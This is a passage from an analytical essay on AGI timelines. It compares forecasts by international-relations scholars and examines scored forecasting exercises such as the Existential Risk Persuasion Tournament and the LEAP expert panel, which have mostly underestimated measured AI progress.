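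Putting the chance at 1 percent over sixteen years is a very strong claim, equivalent to a constant chance of about 0.06 percent a year, or one in 1,600. Lindsay derives this figure from a principle about minds, without a base rate or a model of technical progress. Near-certainty based on one large idea was typical of Tetlock's hedgehogs, who scored worse than his foxes.

Much of the disagreement over dates comes from disagreement over definitions:

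| | What would count as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | Autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across many kinds of thinking | In 15 to 30 years |
| Brundage | Computers do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
| Zweibelson | An artificial intellect far beyond people in all relevant areas | Within a decade |
| Lindsay | One system that exceeds people in all areas of thinking | Chance of about zero in 2027, 2030 or 2041 |

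Lindsay's definition is so demanding that he would be right if people kept even one advantage over computers. If computers were doing nearly all paid computer work by the end of 2027 but people were still better at something, Brundage and Lindsay would both have forecast correctly. Brundage himself complains that AGI has too many meanings to be very useful, so a scholar who objects to the definitions isn't necessarily objecting to short timelines.

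### The essay a year later

Lindsay wrote in November 2025 that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces plausible text whether or not it is true. He granted that AI would outdo people at many specific tasks, but his examples, chess and Go, understated what AI could already do. Four months earlier, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. The answers had to be proofs, and graders give little credit to an argument that only sounds convincing.

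Chess programs play only chess, but companies now use the same general models for mathematics, programming and research. Lindsay's "big if" about AI development also looks less doubtful now that AI writes most of the leading companies' code, though people still direct the work.

His claim about judgment, that people supply the goals and values behind a decision, is harder to check because no test can show which goals a country ought to have.

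None of this settles Lindsay's forecast. AI still does not exceed people in all areas, so by his definition AGI has not arrived, and the first of his three years has not begun. But such rapid progress should have raised the estimate of a forecaster who started near zero, unless she thought this kind of progress could never lead to AGI. Lindsay does seem to think that, in which case no test result short of AGI itself would change his estimate.

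### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics can make a strong case without Lindsay's number. Brundage accepts that trial and error works when the system can find out whether it succeeded. A mathematician or programmer can often check an answer in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a strategy worked in a great-power war. Such wars are also rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy adapts. Fearon makes a similar point when he says that forecasts of such events have no real data to test them against. AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics long before it became reliable at strategy.

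Governments and armies would still have to carry out even a brilliant plan. Fearon imagines AGI designing an excellent swarm of drones. People would still have to build the factories, buy the drones, train the soldiers and settle thousands of small disputes between people who want different things. Some questions, such as how many lives a piece of territory is worth, have no correct answer for a machine to find. If this is right, knowing when a company will announce AGI might not help much in predicting when world politics will change.

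Believing a bad forecast could also be dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that a country might attack a rival's AI program because its leaders believed the rival was about to gain a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon was possible. Weisiger likewise thinks that military AI will destabilize politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how quickly it will matter. A scholar who takes this danger seriously has a reason to demand more evidence for a short timeline than for an election forecast, even without any general doubt about forecasting.

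Michael Horowitz's career fits this reading. He forecast for Tetlock's team and recruited others to it. In September 2025 he and Lauren Kahn published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* in *Foreign Affairs*. Henry and Shattuck cite the essay for the view that the excitement may give way to politics as usual. Given his forecasting work, Horowitz is very unlikely to have doubted short timelines out of a dislike of forecasts.

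The best reply to the sceptics is that AI has already improved at one kind of political judgment with slow feedback. On tournament questions about world events, which take weeks or months to resolve, the best systems now do about as well as top human forecasters. The argument about factories and armies also supports a long delay between AGI and its political effects, but AGI could still arrive soon. A defence ministry that expected a ten-year delay would still want to know when AGI was likely to arrive.

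### What the journals have accepted

Most of these texts are essays, commissioned papers or preprints. Refereed IR journals publish a good deal about AI but very little about when AGI will arrive. Ingvild Bode's review of IR scholarship on AI finds that the four main themes are the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. The winter 2026 issue of *International Security* contains two articles on AI, one about cyberdefence and one about surprise attacks. No title in that issue or the spring and summer issues mentions AGI.

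In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) predicts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprises. He argues that intelligence agencies often lack adequate data, that adversaries can corrupt the data they do have, and that leaders may misread or politicize the results. The article's publication suggests that the journal's reviewers had no rule against predictions, at least undated and sceptical ones. In a shorter version, *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner warns against trusting AI alone with strategic decisions.

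Steven Miller, editor-in-chief of *International Security* according to Harvard's Belfer Center, co-wrote *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller 2026), the introduction to a special issue on AI and decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller set aside "the singularity", the point at which AI would surpass people and escape their control. They call claims that AGI has arrived or is about to arrive "unfounded", arguing that language models only imitate deliberation and judgment by predicting which symbol comes next. They worry more that leaders will trust such systems too much.

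In the same article, they predict that existing AI systems will contribute more directly to decisions about war, and call this "imminent and inevitable". One of the field's most important gatekeepers is therefore willing to make a confident prediction about AI. He rejects claims that AGI is near because he thinks people misunderstand the technology, which is close to Lindsay's reason. We can't tell from his published view how he would treat a manuscript arguing for AGI by 2030, since editors often publish arguments they disagree with, but its author might still worry about his reaction.

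No author or editor appears to have published an account of how reviewers treated a manuscript about AGI timelines. The claim that distrust of forecasts kept such work out of IR journals is therefore an inference from the small number of published articles, and there are simpler explanations. Few IR scholars have the technical knowledge to defend a date (Weisiger says he lacks it), so they may not have submitted many such manuscripts. An article about AGI in 2027 could also be out of date by the time a journal printed it, whereas Perry World House published its essays seven weeks after the conference. Editors could help narrow down the explanations by counting the manuscripts on AGI they have received since 2023 and reporting the reviewers' objections.

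## What scored forecasts of AI progress have shown

A reviewer of a manuscript about AGI by 2030 might object that people have always been bad at predicting AI. That objection can now be checked against scored forecasts, most of which come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute also runs the comparison of AI forecasters with superforecasters. It held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts since June 2025. Tetlock co-wrote the main papers on both the tournament and the panel.

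### Four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with many nearer events. Roughly half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on one of the threats. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But one of its tables lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so the 80 and 89 are almost certainly reversed.

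Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. In later stages, the superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

The institute could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but this wasn't practical for dates as distant as 2100. For dates after 2030 it therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and those who come closest score highest. People who do this well tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar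 notes that they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. The institute gave separate prizes for well-argued explanations.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent chance. For human extinction, which included a fall in population below 5,000, the figures were 3 and 0.38 percent.

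Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also blamed the format, in which strangers exchanged written comments and sometimes waited a week for a reply. According to another comment there, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, so the experts were not a neutral sample.

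The teams argued that advanced AI might be far off partly because people had a poor record of forecasting it. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. A poor record is a good reason to be less certain, but it justifies a low probability only if the past errors were mostly overestimates of progress.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Three were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

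| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In all four cases, AI did better than the forecasters had anticipated. Their low probabilities alone don't show this, because forecasters can also give an outcome a low probability when they expect too much. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent for the Olympiad and the experts' 8.6 percent get terrible Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84.

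The experts' AI forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters'. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four results together makes the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. That calculation treats the results as independent, but much the same advance in language models produced all four. If they count as a single surprise, they are only 2 to 4 times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

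*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests in which forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had professional forecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU, and their forecasts were much too low. Forecasts in his follow-up contest for 2023 were again much too low. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did in that second contest, so the experts' lead in the XPT may not hold generally. The contests also shared some benchmarks with the XPT, so their results are only partly independent of the XPT's.

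### Why the two groups tied

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering on their own subjects. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Experts did better on AI but not overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

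The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their error was smaller than the superforecasters' for AI but larger for climate technology. So forecasters underestimated progress in AI in particular, not in technology in general.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Tetlock's experts had also done worse than similar rules in his 2005 study. The rules did well partly because many of the XPT questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

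The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, although the institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. This may be because, as Karger and colleagues found, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores in 2024 even if one thinks AI will level off soon afterwards and the other thinks it will take over AI research in the 2030s, so scoring their 2024 forecasts can't distinguish between them.

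In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. How a question is asked can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds and gave examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The question format probably affects superforecasters and experts less, but nobody has measured how much less.

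### A standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its members new questions every month and will run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The researchers set the rules for judging each outcome in advance and tie pay to accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

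The four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. IR scholars were not one of the groups, but the result makes it less likely that discipline explains much of what a person expects from AI.

The question behind the panel's most quoted early result was badly reported. LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant. The paper, as first released in November 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one. But LEAP had asked what percentage of its own panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

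These are different quantities. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best answer to LEAP's question is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

which is higher than the probability she believes. Someone who considers rapid progress impossible, but thinks a tenth of his colleagues are enthusiasts, should answer 10 percent.

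After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the answers themselves, because at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had given his own probability, and others probably did too. The institute chose the question's odd wording because a vote in 2030 would give it an outcome to score.

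Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI completes about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. LEAP offered no slower option. A co-author of the paper replied that "best matching" also covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

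### What the panel expects now

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panelists about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

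The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent probability that AGI would arrive and, if it did, 2050 as the year. On the same condition, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent probability, with 2047 as the year if AGI arrived.

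The experts' 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI coming this century. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5 percent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The same arithmetic gives a 20 percent chance by 2039. These numbers are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. They are still far above Lindsay's "approximately zero" for 2041, though his definition is stricter.

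The milestone is also so demanding that a great deal could happen before AI reaches it. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and economists would not qualify if it fell short in one other office job.

LEAP's shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best system succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

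The experts' forecasts also imply a sudden slowdown. They expected the figure to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, but to take until 2030 to reach 8 hours, a similar proportional increase. Superforecasters expected it to reach 8 hours by 2028.

### Dates that moved both ways

Some of the best-known forecasters of short timelines moved their dates later during 2025, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains one such change. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite possible, but it didn't happen. He now thought AI was unlikely to do month-long tasks reliably by the start of 2028, and that automating all AI research by then would probably require a breakthrough that departed from the trend. He accepted that steady progress on METR's measure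 might make automation by 2033 more likely, but didn't think this outweighed the other considerations.

In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again, as did other prominent forecasters. By their own grading, progress had run at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of that speed, the scenario implies that AI will be able to take over a leading company's programming in mid-2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland said their dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their timelines are therefore conditional, and IR scholars are well placed to help estimate how likely governments are to intervene.

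In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, the more sceptical group about AI in 2022, rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89.

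Repeated changes to a forecast date don't show that the forecaster knows nothing. A forecaster who is at 40 percent today and expects to be at 60 percent next year should say 60 percent now. If she is using her evidence properly, she shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, and over time some revisions will go each way. Dates that moved later after a slow year and earlier after a fast one fit this pattern, although they would look much the same if the forecasters were overreacting to the latest news.

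### Which forecasts deserve a discount

Public predictions by famous people have a worse record, and they erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 4, 2026, four had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

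These five claims are a poor sample because they were picked for their boldness, and the errors counted as misses differ widely. Amodei was closer than Hinton, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Still, the contrast with the XPT is useful to a reviewer. Discounting the dates that company leaders announce would have made them more accurate. Applying the same discount to the XPT experts would have made their forecasts worse, for instance by cutting the probability they gave for the Olympiad from 8.6 percent to 4.3 percent. A reviewer who distrusts every forecast of rapid progress equally ignores this difference. On AI's measured abilities, the scored forecasts have mostly been too low.

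Nobody has yet scored forecasts of an AI takeoff or of its effects on world politics. Benchmarks, the Olympiad and METR's tasks all measure what AI can do on problems with checkable answers, and a high score on them doesn't establish that AI will soon speed up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey with questions about this possibility. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces another LEAP survey, with questions about democratic backsliding in the largest economies and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. If a manuscript argues from fast AI progress to a shift in the balance of power, only the forecasts of AI progress have a track record.

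The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.
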